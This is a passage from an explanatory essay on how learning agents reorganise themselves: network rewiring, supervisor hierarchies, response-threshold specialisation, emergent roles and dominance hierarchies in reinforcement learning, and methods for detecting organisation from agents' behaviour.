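2. A neighbour whose cluster would gain more than that amount makes a bid.
3. The first supervisor hands the agents over to the bidder that offers the largest combined gain.

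Cluster size is limited. Each trade increases the total strength of the relationships inside clusters, and trading ends when no single trade can increase it further, so the result may not be the best possible clustering. The total is also not directly related to how well the system performs its tasks. Zhang and colleagues expect only that good clusters will make supervision more effective.

Supervisors influence learning through rules, which forbid an action in certain situations, and suggestions, which make an action more or less likely. Suggestions have less effect as an agent gains experience of a situation. Suppose an agent passes tasks to a certain neighbour with probability 0.2, and its supervisor encourages this with a strength of 0.5. If the situation is new to the agent, the probability rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Once the agent has met the situation 1,000 times, the same suggestion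 has half the effect and would raise the probability from 0.2 to only 0.4.

The tests used 324 agents. When tasks arrived at the four sides of the grid, unsupervised agents took 13,000 time units to settle, agents in fixed clusters of 36 took 8,500, and agents with a negotiated hierarchy took 6,500. The average time per task was 33.5 without supervision and about 29 with any of the hierarchies. Compared with fixed clusters, negotiation therefore made learning faster but hardly changed the final result.

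The hierarchy mattered more when all the tasks arrived in one corner. Unsupervised agents did not settle, because tasks kept circulating in the corner while agents elsewhere stood idle. Fixed clusters of nine agents also failed to settle. Some supervisors of overloaded clusters saw that neighbouring clusters were even more overloaded, concluded that their own agents had spare capacity, and gave the wrong instructions. The system settled after 10,500 time units with a negotiated hierarchy, whose clusters averaged 25 agents, and after 12,500 with fixed clusters of 36.

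### Peers and superiors

Kota and colleagues let each pair of agents that know of each other choose whether to remain acquaintances, become peers, or become superior and subordinate. Their choice affects where work goes. An agent that cannot immediately do a job looks for a suitable subordinate. If it has none and lacks the skill itself, it tries its peers and, as a last resort, hands the job back to a superior. Authority links are not allowed to form a circle, because a job could then travel round it for ever.

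The two agents consult their records and work out together how each possible change would have affected past work:

value = Δload(x) + Δload(y) + Δload(others) + Δmessages + Δreorganisation

The value of each option includes terms for the load on each of the two agents, the load on everyone else, the resources used by messages and the resources needed to make the change. Reductions count as positive and increases as negative. The pair chooses the option with the highest value, which may be to change nothing. These agents learn through what they keep in memory, while their parameters stay the same. Kota and colleagues also tried Q-learning, but it needed a separate learner for every possible pair and failed to learn useful values.

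Each link in this model takes time to maintain, because an agent must look through its contacts whenever it has a job to place. With this delay, the depot might never become flat. Suppose each colleague on a courier's list adds 1 second to every job, including jobs that go elsewhere. A direct link still saves 3 seconds, but only on jobs that go to that colleague. If a courier's jobs go equally to its three colleagues, each link saves an average of 1 second per job and adds 1 second, so the courier gains nothing. It would link only to a colleague that takes more than a third of its handovers, and the depot would keep its hierarchy with perhaps a few shortcuts.

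In simulations that started with up to 25 agents, the method earned on average about 80% of the profit of an ideal central system that knew every agent's skills and workload at no cost. Reconsidering relations also takes effort, and when Kota and colleagues made this effort expensive, agents that reconsidered all their relations at every step ran the whole organisation at a loss, while agents that reconsidered only a few at random lost little.

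Old experience can also mislead agents. In one test the agents gradually lost skills, so they could no longer repeat some of their past dealings. Agents that gave every past dealing equal weight reached 78% of the ideal profit, not far above the 72% that agents reached by changing relations at random. Agents that gave less weight to older dealings reached 88%.

### Newer systems

Most of the agents described so far share a goal, but self-interested agents can also learn whom to avoid. Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, studied agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both exploit. Each agent learned separately how to treat each neighbour and whether to drop one that had exploited it. Cooperators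 gathered in clusters, away from the exploiters. The programmers made this clustering more likely by having an agent that drops a neighbour look for a new one with habits like its own.

Knowing more about neighbours does not always help cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents that could identify their opponents learned to exploit those that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated.

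Similar methods have reached agents built on language models. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentNet*, give each link a weight w and update it after a task with a measure of success S:

w ← αw + (1 − α)S

This is Gaston's update with β = 1 − α. The agents begin fully connected, and the system removes links whose weight falls below a threshold, so this network loses links over time, whereas the depot's gained them. The agents' parameters stay fixed, and they learn by storing records of successful work, which also leads them to specialise. It is less clear how much the links matter, because in the published pseudocode an agent that forwards a task chooses the best match from all the other agents, linked or not. If the software works in the same way, the weights record which agents have worked well together without restricting later collaborations.

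Two systems use reinforcement learning to train how agents choose their links. In *TopoDIM* (2026), each agent has its own neural network, which decides on a link from the task and the current states of the two agents. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), each agent picks a communication action, and the combined choices form the network. The more centralised *MANTA* (2026) monitors a whole team of agents during a task and reorganises it when the structure is clearly failing, for instance because one branch has too much work or no agent is checking the results. It carries lessons over to the next task without changing the model's parameters, and it outperformed fixed team structures on five benchmarks. It resembles the controlled reorganisation of the soccer team more than the separate decisions of the couriers.

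### Why a network may never settle

The depot became flat because the route through the dispatcher always took 9 seconds. Suppose instead that 4 of those seconds are spent queuing because all four couriers use the dispatcher. Each courier learns that the direct route takes 7 seconds and stops using the dispatcher. The queue disappears, and the route through the dispatcher takes only 5 seconds. Couriers that try it again find it faster than the direct route, so all four return and the queue comes back. Each courier has learned correctly from its own experience, but its estimate is out of date as soon as the others act on theirs.

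The usual guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that an agent's surroundings follow fixed laws. In a 2009 technical report with the same title as their later paper, Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah explain that this assumption fails when agents learn together, because each agent's results depend on what the others do, which keeps changing. Bulka and colleagues describe a case from team formation in which one agent learns to join a team only when a certain neighbour is also free to join, while that neighbour learns to avoid any team that includes the first agent. Rewiring adds to the problem because it also changes which agents affect each other.

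A common remedy is to rewire much more slowly than the agents learn. In the reported tests of the 2007 algorithm, each task had at most a 0.0002 chance of leading to a proposal, so agents had time to adjust between changes. Performance improved steadily, but the designers had no proof that it always would. Slower rewiring does not always work better, though. Weng and Lee's agents reconsidered their links only after a set number of rounds. Cooperation was weaker when this number was intermediate than when it was low, which let cooperators form clusters quickly, or high, which gave agents time to judge their neighbours.

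Gaston's agents rewired nearly 9,000 times in 20,000 steps and showed no sign of stopping. He then tried a more drastic remedy, requiring the proposed new partner to consent. The partner agreed only if it currently valued rewiring above doing nothing. With this rule, the agents made about 154 changes and stopped roughly 1,500 steps after rewiring began. They still formed more teams than agents that rewired at random, but fewer than agents that used the same recommendation rule without consent.

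Kota and colleagues require both agents to agree and penalise each change, so a pair changes its relation only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Their organisations settled into a roughly steady rate of change, which rose when new agents arrived and then fell back. Zhang and colleagues use supervisors to coordinate what the agents try out. Their proof that trading between supervisors ends assumes that relationship strengths stay fixed while it happens. The agents keep learning, so those strengths change and supervisors may start trading again in the next period.

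*Agent Q-Mix* builds on methods that train agents jointly, using information about the whole system, and then let each agent act on what it can observe locally. Joint training makes it easier for each agent to learn while the others are also changing, but it needs someone who can observe and train all the agents at once. It would be hard to use for couriers that belonged to competing firms.

### What kind of change this is

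Nearly all of these changes are rearrangements. The depot's designer had permitted direct messages about handovers, and the couriers made them the normal channel. Zhang and colleagues defined what a supervisor does, while the agents settled how many supervisors to have and who would work under each. A cluster that kept its members and only chose a different supervisor would be an example of reassignment. In the model of Kota and colleagues, agents can build a hierarchy that nobody specified, but only from relations the designers listed.

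As in the contract net, the designers limit how far the agents can reorganise. Experience can change the value agents assign to each action, such as dropping a neighbour or making another agent a subordinate, but it cannot add an action that the programmers left out.

Gaston's hubs come closest to an exception. The agents around a hub depend on it for access to the rest of the network, and Gaston expects them to join the teams it joins. Although an observer might well call the hub a team leader, a role the design does not contain, it gives no orders and follows the same rules as every other agent, so the designer could describe its position by counting its links.

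## Agents that specialise without being given roles

The couriers in the previous examples changed whom they sent work to, but they all still did the same job. Agents that start out identical can also end up doing different jobs. Suppose damaged parcels pile up on a shelf at the depot. Any courier can repack them between rounds, and the designer has not decided who should. All four couriers run the same software, so if one ends up doing nearly all the repacking, something must have made it different from the others.

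### How a small difference grows into a speciality

One explanation comes from the study of social insects. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies* (1998), modelled workers that each have a threshold for every task. A worker with a low threshold responds to weak signs that a task needs doing, while one with a high threshold waits for stronger signs. Doing a task lowers the worker's threshold for it, and not doing the task raises the threshold. A common formula for the probability that an agent responds is:

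P = s² / (s² + θ²)

Here, s is the demand for the task and θ is the agent's threshold, or reluctance. When s equals θ, the agent responds half the time.

At the depot, let s be the number of damaged parcels on the shelf, and let the north and east couriers both start with a threshold of θ = 5. When the shelf holds five parcels, each courier responds with probability 0.50. Suppose the north courier repacks them and the east courier drives on. If repacking lowers a courier's threshold by 2 and driving on raises it by 2, the north courier's θ falls to 3 and the east courier's rises to 7. The table shows what happens if the shelf reaches five parcels again and the north courier repacks them again.

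| | North courier's θ | East courier's θ | North courier responds | East courier responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one repacking | 3 | 7 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| After two repackings | 1 | 9 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The code does not favour the north courier. As long as both couriers respond or both drive on, their thresholds move together and the couriers stay identical. The first time they act differently, one happens to respond while the other drives on. The one that responded is then more likely to do the work, and becomes more likely still each time it does. The couriers are learning agents in the sense that a parameter, θ, changes with experience.

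Demand also changes, and *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* describes it as growing by a fixed amount each period and falling in proportion to the share of agents doing the task. A specialist that keeps the shelf nearly empty therefore makes its colleagues less likely to help. With only two parcels on the shelf, the north courier, whose threshold is 3, responds with probability 0.31, and the east courier, whose threshold is 7, responds with probability 0.08. The north courier is then about four times as likely to respond, compared with about twice as likely when there were five parcels. If the north courier breaks down and the pile grows to 14, the east courier responds with probability 0.80 and the parcels still get repacked.

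Without the learning rule, the agents would need different thresholds from the start, as in the same researchers' earlier model, *Fixed response thresholds and the regulation of division of labor in insect societies* (1998). Engineers have applied the idea to robot swarms. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes robots that accumulate a stimulus over time and switch from waiting to foraging when it reaches a threshold. The model is biologically incomplete, since Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) report that response thresholds alone cannot explain how real social insects divide their work.

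The designer chooses the tasks, the signals and the rule for changing θ, but not which agent becomes the specialist. A courier with no threshold for repacking could never specialise in it. The depot's new division of labour is a rearrangement, because couriers could already repack.

### Repairing failures of cooperation

In a theory from IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, the designer specifies less about the system's purpose. A group there led by Marie-Pierre Gleizes has worked since 1995 on what it calls adaptive multi-agent systems. Each agent has a local goal and does not know what the system as a whole is for. It looks for situations in which it is failing to cooperate with its neighbours, and acts to end them. As a result, the whole system is supposed to perform the right function.

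In their lecture slides *Self-Organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gleizes and Picard show how a system's organisation can determine its function. Their example has five agents, which are an adder, a multiplier, and three agents that hold the numbers 2, 10 and 100. If the multiplier takes 2 and 10 and the adder then adds 100, the output is 120. If the agents holding 10 and 100 swap places, the output is 210. The system computes something different even though each agent does the same thing as before. On this view, agents that find the right organisation have solved the problem.

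An agent is cooperative, in this theory, if it meets three conditions. Gleizes and Picard list seven ways of failing them, for which the depot offers examples:

| Condition | Ways of failing | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands every signal without ambiguity | Incomprehension, ambiguity | An address matches two streets |
| What it learns is useful for its reasoning | Incompetence, unproductiveness | A message contains nothing the courier can act on |
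| Its reasoning leads to actions that are useful to others | Conflict, concurrency, uselessness | Two couriers set off to collect the same parcel |

The central claim is the functional adequacy theorem, which Gleizes and Picard credit to Camps and colleagues (1998). It holds that for any system that does its job in a given environment, there is a system made up entirely of cooperating parts that does an equivalent job. If this is right, a designer can consider only cooperative systems without giving up any function. But the theorem establishes only that such a system exists, not that agents will reach it by repairing one local failure after another. The IRIT group also makes a stronger claim, that the collective function is adequate whenever every agent acts cooperatively. Gleizes and Picard more cautiously call cooperation a heuristic for moving in the right direction.

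The theory assumes that agents are benevolent, which rules out couriers from competing firms. It also assumes that when the whole system goes wrong, some agent will notice a failure locally. If an error in the address file shifted every house number by two, the couriers could cooperate perfectly and still leave every parcel at the wrong door. The theory deals with this by also requiring cooperation between the system and its environment, so that a customer's complaint would count as a failure. Somebody still has to make sure the complaint reaches an agent in a form it recognises.

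The designer still has considerable work to do, including identifying the agents, listing every uncooperative situation each type might meet, and writing a response to each one. For the box-carrying robots whose corridors became one-way, the designers wrote rules for robots that blocked each other, such as moving sideways or giving priority to the robot closer to its goal. These rules cleared blockages, but the robots kept making the same mistakes. The designers then had each robot learn by remembering where it had met robots heading the other way, so that it could avoid those places. The robots have no concept of a corridor and do not communicate with each other. Gleizes and Picard acknowledge that the robots need to know their absolute position and that the parameters are hard to set.

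### When the reward pays for roles

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once by trial and error from rewards. As their parameters change, the jobs they do can change too. If the designer rewards agents for having different roles, the appearance of roles is weak evidence that agents can organise themselves in ways the designer did not specify.

Some methods explicitly reward agents for developing roles. In ROMA (2020), each agent works out its role during training. According to *CORD* (2025), ROMA separates the roles using mutual information, a measure of how much an agent's role and its history of observations reveal about each other. *R3DM* (2025) adds a reward for behaving differently in different roles. The agents work out what each role involves, but the designer has to set the number of roles in advance, which already decides a good deal about the team.

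A reward can also favour roles without mentioning them. In *Emergence of Roles in Robotic Teams with Model Sharing and Limited Communication* (2025), a robot earns reward for collecting resources, being close to adversaries and being far from its allies. The paper describes the resulting roles as implicit. But robots that earn more by keeping apart will tend to spread out, so the reward already favoured at least the spatial side of their roles.

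*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) used a reward with no such term. Seven agents shared an orchard and a river, and apples grew back only while the river was clean enough. Every agent's reward was the number of apples the whole team ate. The agents shared one small language model with fixed parameters, but each had its own adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to the model. After training, three agents ate apples, three cleaned the river and ate none, and one hardly moved. The team ate an average of 93 apples per episode. When all seven agents used a single adapter, they behaved alike and the average was 0.1, because the apples soon run out if every agent eats, and none are picked if every agent cleans.

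Separate parameters alone did not make the agents specialise, however. The agents that divided the work had chosen their actions from a menu of feasible options. When Mao and Perrault replaced the menu with free-form commands, all seven agents became eaters, even with separate adapters. The designers had not specified any cleaners, but their choice of interface affected whether cleaners appeared. Feedback can also affect whether agents specialise. In *LangMARL* (2026), two coding agents with no assigned roles became an implementer and a reviewer over five rounds of training, helped by a central critic that judged each agent's contribution.

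### Pecking orders that nobody programmed

Cleaners and eaters both help their team. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that had no common goal. The agents played Chicken, a game in which each of two players chooses "hawk" or "dove". An agent's reward depends on both choices:

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
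|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

An agent does best by playing hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk, so a pair of agents has two stable outcomes. In each, one agent dominates and the other yields.

Rachum and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm to train 300 separate populations of six agents. Each agent had its own neural network. In every episode the agents met in random pairs, and each agent could see only its opponent's identifying number. The agents received only the payoffs in the table as reward, with nothing extra for forming a hierarchy.

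Each population settled into a stable pattern of who yielded to whom. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. The 300 populations reached 248 different ones, and none appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A yields to B, B yields to C and C yields to A. In the other 231, the agents formed a single ranking from top to bottom.

The straight rankings are more surprising than the dominance. Only 720 of the 32,768 possible patterns, or about 2%, are straight rankings, so they would be rare if each pair had settled its relationship independently. The payoffs apply to one pair at a time and don't discourage cycles. The rankings probably arise because each agent uses one network against all its opponents, so an agent that succeeds with hawk against one becomes more likely to play it against the others.

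Dominance depended on agents' ability to recognise each other. When Rachum and colleagues replaced a growing share of the identifying numbers with random ones, the dominance relationships weakened. In preliminary experiments with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

The researchers also tested whether newcomers would adopt an existing hierarchy. They kept some agents from a trained population, replaced the others with untrained agents that were given the same identifying numbers, and trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with each other matched the old hierarchy with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

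The experienced agents could influence those relationships only indirectly. They kept playing hawk against newcomers with numbers they had always dominated, and a newcomer that fought back received −10. They yielded to newcomers with numbers that had dominated them. A newcomer with a high-ranking number therefore won its early games against them, and probably carried the habit of playing hawk into its games with other newcomers. The rank had become attached to the number, so it outlasted the agent that first won it.

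The design had six equal players and no ranks, so an observer has to add a term that the design lacks to describe what the players did. The hierarchy is therefore a new kind of structure. It was hardly unexpected, though, because Rachum and colleagues wanted the simplest game that could produce dominance, and chose Chicken for its two opposite stable outcomes.

In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hierarchy among agents with a common goal. Three agents learned to push a box past obstacles to a target. The researchers estimated how much each agent's actions depended on the positions and speeds of the others, and called the agent with the most net influence the leader. They ran each version of the task six times, with different random initial weights in the agents' networks. When the target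 was at the top left, the agent that began directly behind the box led throughout in three runs. In the other three, leadership passed between agents as the task went from straight pushing to turning.

These leaders give no orders. Chen and colleagues also classify a team as hierarchical whenever one agent has more influence than another. Three measured influences are almost never exactly equal, so nearly any team would pass this test, including an untrained one. The more useful finding is that the same task and reward led to two different patterns of leadership.

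### How much the reward and the environment had already decided

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that the agents organised anything, because the reward or the environment may have allowed only one sensible structure, which the agents merely found.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out when a team of specialists can get a higher reward than a team whose agents all behave alike. In its model, each agent divides its effort between tasks. A function T turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and a function U combines the scores into the team's reward.

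In a hypothetical depot with two couriers and two zones, the reward is the score of the worse-served zone. If a zone's score is the larger of the two couriers' efforts there, the reward is 0.5 when both couriers split their day evenly and 1 when each takes a different zone. If a zone's score is the couriers' average effort, the reward is 0.5 in both cases, so specialising gains nothing.

Amir and colleagues prove a general version. Specialists can earn more reward than a uniform team if T gives a higher score when effort on a task is unequal and a better score on any task raises the total reward. The exception is when the best uniform plan puts everyone on the same task. Specialising has no advantage if T gives a higher score when effort is equal. A designer can often check this before the agents start learning. However, the result is about the best possible teams, and agents may fail to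 learn the best behaviour.

The environment can matter as much as the reward. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, trained pairs of agents in simulated kitchens to cook and serve soup. They predicted that agents would specialise when the kitchen made it hard for both to do the whole job side by side. Their estimate of the speed-up from a second cook is:

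S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ)

Here fᵢ is step i's share of the work, and sᵢ is 2 if both agents can do that step at the same time and 1 if only one can. If half the work needs the only pot, S = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. If both agents can do every step at the same time, S = 2, and dividing the steps between them has no advantage over each agent making its own soup.

Across 3,200 kitchens, 74.9% of the teams specialised. A classifier built on this estimate was right 74.2% of the time, about as often as always guessing "specialists" would have been. In a smaller experiment where all the kitchens were the same size, the prediction was right 90.9% of the time, although only 58% of the teams had specialised.

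Mao and Perrault also found that the layout of a kitchen affected how agents worked together. In a kitchen where each cook could reach everything, one did almost all the work and the other spent 72% of its choices waiting. When neither could finish a soup alone, the same training method produced cooks that passed ingredients across the counter and delivered between seven and eight soups per episode. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* cites earlier research reporting that location can create short-term specialists without thresholds. For example, a courier parked next to the shelf of damaged parcels might repack more of them because it is nearby.

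The objection would be weaker if agents settled on a structure that the reward did not favour, and Mieczkowski and colleagues found some evidence that they do. As the number of possible situations in a kitchen grew, agents specialised more, even where two generalists would in theory have been more efficient. The researchers suggest that this is because a narrow job is easier to learn. If so, the difficulty of learning helps to shape the organisation, although a designer who knows about this tendency could still plan for it.

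The objection would also be weaker if one set-up led to several stable outcomes. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues list multiple equilibria among the characteristics that self-organising systems can have. To find them, researchers have to train the same system many times and compare all the results. Mieczkowski and colleagues kept only the most successful of the runs for each kitchen, which is reasonable for their question but hides any variety among the rest. Mao and Perrault checked which agents cleaned and which ate in only one training run, and another run might have produced two cleaners or four.

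Most of the 248 hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues found differ only in which agent holds which rank, so they are weaker evidence of variety than they appear. The 231 straight rankings all have the same structure once the agents' numbers are removed. Chance decided which agent came top, much as it decided which courier became the repacker, and structurally that is reassignment. The 17 patterns with cycles are different structures, as are the two patterns of leadership among the box-pushing agents.

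The experiment with newcomers is harder for the sceptic to explain. The game, the payoffs and the untrained agents were the same each time, yet the newcomers tended to adopt whichever order the experienced agents had brought with them. A designer who fully knew the reward and the environment could have predicted that some agents would dominate others, but would also have needed to know the population's history to predict which ones.

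## How to tell that a new organisation has formed

Rachum and colleagues could find each dominance hierarchy because they knew in advance to record which agent yielded in each pair. An observer of a working system usually has a log of messages and actions but does not know in advance what to look for. The observer may overlook an organisation in the log, which will almost certainly also contain patterns that look like an organisation but arose by chance.

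### How much an agent's identity reveals about its work

Division of labour is probably the easiest part of an organisation to measure. In a group that divides its work, knowing who is about to act makes it easier to guess what they will do. Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues (2004), in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology*, turned this idea into a measure for animal groups, and it works equally well for software agents. One version is:

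D = I(agent; task) / H(task), where I(agent; task) = H(task) − H(task | agent)

H(task) is the entropy of tasks, meaning the observer's uncertainty about the next task. H(task | agent) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows which agent will do it. The difference, I(agent; task), is the mutual information between agent and task. All three are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

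Suppose the depot's four couriers do equal numbers of jobs, and four tasks are equally common: delivering, loading vans, repacking damaged parcels and checking handovers. The observer then starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

| How the couriers choose tasks | Uncertainty once the courier is known | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Each does only its own task | 0 bits | (2 − 0) / 2 = 1 |
| Each does its own task 70% of the time and each other task 10% | 1.36 bits | (2 − 1.36) / 2 = 0.32 |
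| Each chooses at random | 2 bits | (2 − 2) / 2 = 0 |

Couriers that do their own task 70% of the time get the middle score, which is lower than most people would guess. Even at 90%, with the rest of their time spread evenly over the other tasks, they score only 0.69.

This version measures how well the agent predicts the task, but not the reverse. With eight couriers, two on each task, the score is still 1, although knowing that somebody is repacking doesn't show which of two couriers it is. Dividing by the entropy of agents, which is now 3 bits, gives 0.67. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, uses both versions. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* (Ramesh and Taborsky, 2026) divides by the geometric mean of the two entropies, which would give 0.82. Scores from different studies are comparable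 only if the researchers used the same divisor.

Too little data makes the score too high. If the observer has seen each courier do only one job, every courier has been perfectly consistent, and the score is 1 unless all four jobs were the same. Even with ten jobs from each courier, couriers choosing at random would score about 0.1 on average instead of 0. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) describes a correction by Vinh and colleagues, which subtracts the average mutual information of random data, and argues for a different one.

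A very lopsided group can also get a high score. Suppose the north courier makes 97 deliveries while each of the other three does a single job of a different kind. The score is 1, because knowing which courier did a job is enough to know what kind of job it was. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) deals with this by adding a measure of utilisation, the entropy of the agents' shares of the work divided by the maximum possible entropy. For these couriers, utilisation is only 0.12.

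The observer also has to choose the list of tasks, which is a more basic difficulty. If the list contains only deliveries to the four zones, a courier that stops delivering and starts inspecting parcels disappears from the data. An observer who uses only the designer's categories can therefore detect a rearrangement of known tasks but may miss a new kind of structure. Counting the role names that agents invent doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can call itself an inspector without inspecting any parcels.

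### Inferring roles from behaviour

Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025), at Université Grenoble Alpes and the defence company Thales, have tried to infer roles and goals from the agents' behaviour instead of listing them beforehand. Their method, described in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is part of MOISE+MARL, a framework that combines the MOISE+ notation with agents that learn by changing their parameters. The framework can also impose an organisation on those agents while they train.

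To impose a role, the designer writes a rule that takes an agent's history and latest observation and returns the actions it may choose next. The rule has a hardness between 0 and 1. At 1, the agent can choose only from the permitted actions. At 0.9, it has a one in ten chance of being free to choose any action. The designer can add a penalty for actions outside the role. A goal becomes a bonus, which the agent earns when its history contains a sequence that the designer considers typical of reaching that goal. Leaving out the value of later steps, the agent learns from:

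reward = R + Σ bonus / (1 − p + ε) + (1 − h) × penalty

R is the ordinary task reward, h is the hardness and the penalty is a negative number. The sum covers the missions in force at that moment. For each mission, p is 1 if it is an obligation and 0 if it is a permission. ε is a small positive number; if it is 0.1, the software multiplies the bonus for an obligation by 10 and for a permission by about 0.9.

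In the depot, a north courier with a hardness of 1 could turn only into northern streets. It would earn a bonus whenever its history included collecting and then delivering a northern parcel, but it would still have to learn a good route.

The method for finding an organisation is called TEMM, short for Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL. After training, it takes the trajectories of the agents, which are records of what each one observed and did over many test episodes, and works through them in three steps:

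1. **Roles.** TEMM groups similar histories by hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree of groups within groups. Agents whose histories all contain the same long sequence have the same role.
2. **Goals.** It uses K-means, a method that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters, to find paths that successful teams follow through their joint observations. It then picks points on these paths as goals, such as a narrow stage that all the agents seem to pass through together.
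3. **Missions and duties.** A set of goals that one or more agents achieve becomes a mission. If the agents in a role pursue that mission and nothing else during some period, TEMM records an obligation. If they may also pursue other goals, it records a permission.

TEMM then calculates organisational fit, which measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches the roles and goals it has just inferred. Soulé and colleagues informally describe this fit as the sum of a role gap and a goal gap, but in their results a higher number means a better match. A separate consistency score compares the inferred organisation with the one the designer imposed.

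The researchers used four simulated environments. In each, they used several algorithms to train agents without an organisation, and kept the algorithm whose agents earned the most reward. They then used that algorithm to train new agents with an imposed organisation at a hardness of 1.

| Environment | Algorithm | Fit, free → constrained | Consistency | Mean reward, free → constrained | Standard deviation of reward, free → constrained |
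|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators chasing prey | MADDPG | 0.43 → 0.87 | 0.81 | 200.1 → 245.8 | 21.5 → 15.2 |
| Shared kitchen | MAPPO | 0.48 → 0.91 | 0.89 | 348.2 → 391.2 | 15.6 → 10.4 |
| Warehouse | Q-Mix | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.88 | 257.4 → 307.1 | 18.9 → 13.8 |
| Defence of a computer network | COMA | 0.45 → 0.83 | 0.76 | 162.4 → 188.9 | 17.3 → 11.2 |

The constrained agents also learned faster, which Soulé and colleagues attribute to having fewer behaviours to search. The agents never broke the rules of their roles, but a hardness of 1 made breaking them impossible.

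Soulé and colleagues conclude that value-based algorithms such as Q-Mix produce less stable behaviour than the other three, but they barely explain why. One plausible reason is that a value-based agent takes the action it estimates to be best, so when two estimates are close, a tiny change can switch its behaviour completely. The other algorithms more directly adjust how the agent chooses. However, the published numbers don't clearly support the conclusion. With an imposed organisation, Q-Mix had a smaller deviation in reward than MADDPG and the second-highest consistency score. Each algorithm is also reported in a different environment, so any difference could come from the task.

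### The problem of testing on imposed organisations

These experiments show that TEMM can recover an organisation that its designers put there, but they are much weaker evidence that it can discover one that agents developed on their own.

The MOISE+MARL framework and the TEMM method share an idea of what an organisation is. MOISE+MARL gives agents a bonus when their histories contain a typical sequence, and TEMM identifies roles by searching for sequences that histories have in common. When Soulé and colleagues imposed roles without explicit goals, the fit was only 0.56 to 0.61 in the three environments they report, so most of the increase came with the goals and their bonuses. TEMM would find it much harder to detect an organisation that depended on who may refuse an order and left no common sequence of actions.

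The unconstrained agents' scores of 0.43 to 0.50 are hard to interpret because they could reflect a loose organisation or none at all. Soulé and colleagues report no score for agents that act at random, and clustering will produce groups from almost any data. They also choose the clustering settings by hand and advise users to remove remaining "perturbations" from the results manually. A user who expects to find particular roles, such as a chef and a waiter, could easily adjust the settings until those roles appear.

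They did watch the agents in environments such as the predator chase and confirmed that the constrained ones behaved according to their roles. A stronger test would use scripted agents with a known organisation that the framework had not imposed, and add noise until TEMM could no longer detect it. It should also include agents with no organisation, to measure how often TEMM detects one that isn't there.

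CybMASDE, a later set of tools from the same project, includes a version of TEMM called Auto-TEMM. The tools let designers analyse the agents, revise the organisation and then train the agents again. This may be useful engineering, but it makes the circularity worse. Once designers have trained agents to follow the roles that TEMM found, a high fit is no longer evidence that those roles existed before that training.

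### Coordination or coincidence

Four couriers that ignored each other could still have regular routines, and TEMM might assign each a role even though their behaviour wasn't coordinated. One sign of coordination is synergy, meaning information that several sources provide only in combination. Suppose two couriers each leave the depot early or late at random, and the gate jams only when both leave at the same time. Their two departure times together predict a jam perfectly, but either one alone doesn't help.

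Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it contains synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They divide the information that two sources give about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone. In the gate example, the synergistic part is 1 bit and the other three are 0.

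Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents built on the language model GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. The only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. Their prompts included the history of this feedback, so the agents could learn from context while their parameters stayed fixed.

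Agents that all follow the same strategy usually fail at this game. If the target is 127, the total is 120 when all ten guess 12 and 130 when they all guess 13. They can alternate between the two guesses for ever unless some settle on 12 while the others choose 13. Three agents at 12 and seven at 13 would give 127.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the game's instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also had an invented identity with a name, job and personality. In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

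One test measured synergy between pairs of agents, using their current guesses to predict the pair's next guesses. Another compared the group's error V with the individual guesses X as predictors of the next error:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive Ψ suggests synergy. A negative one is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts information that several agents share once for each of them.

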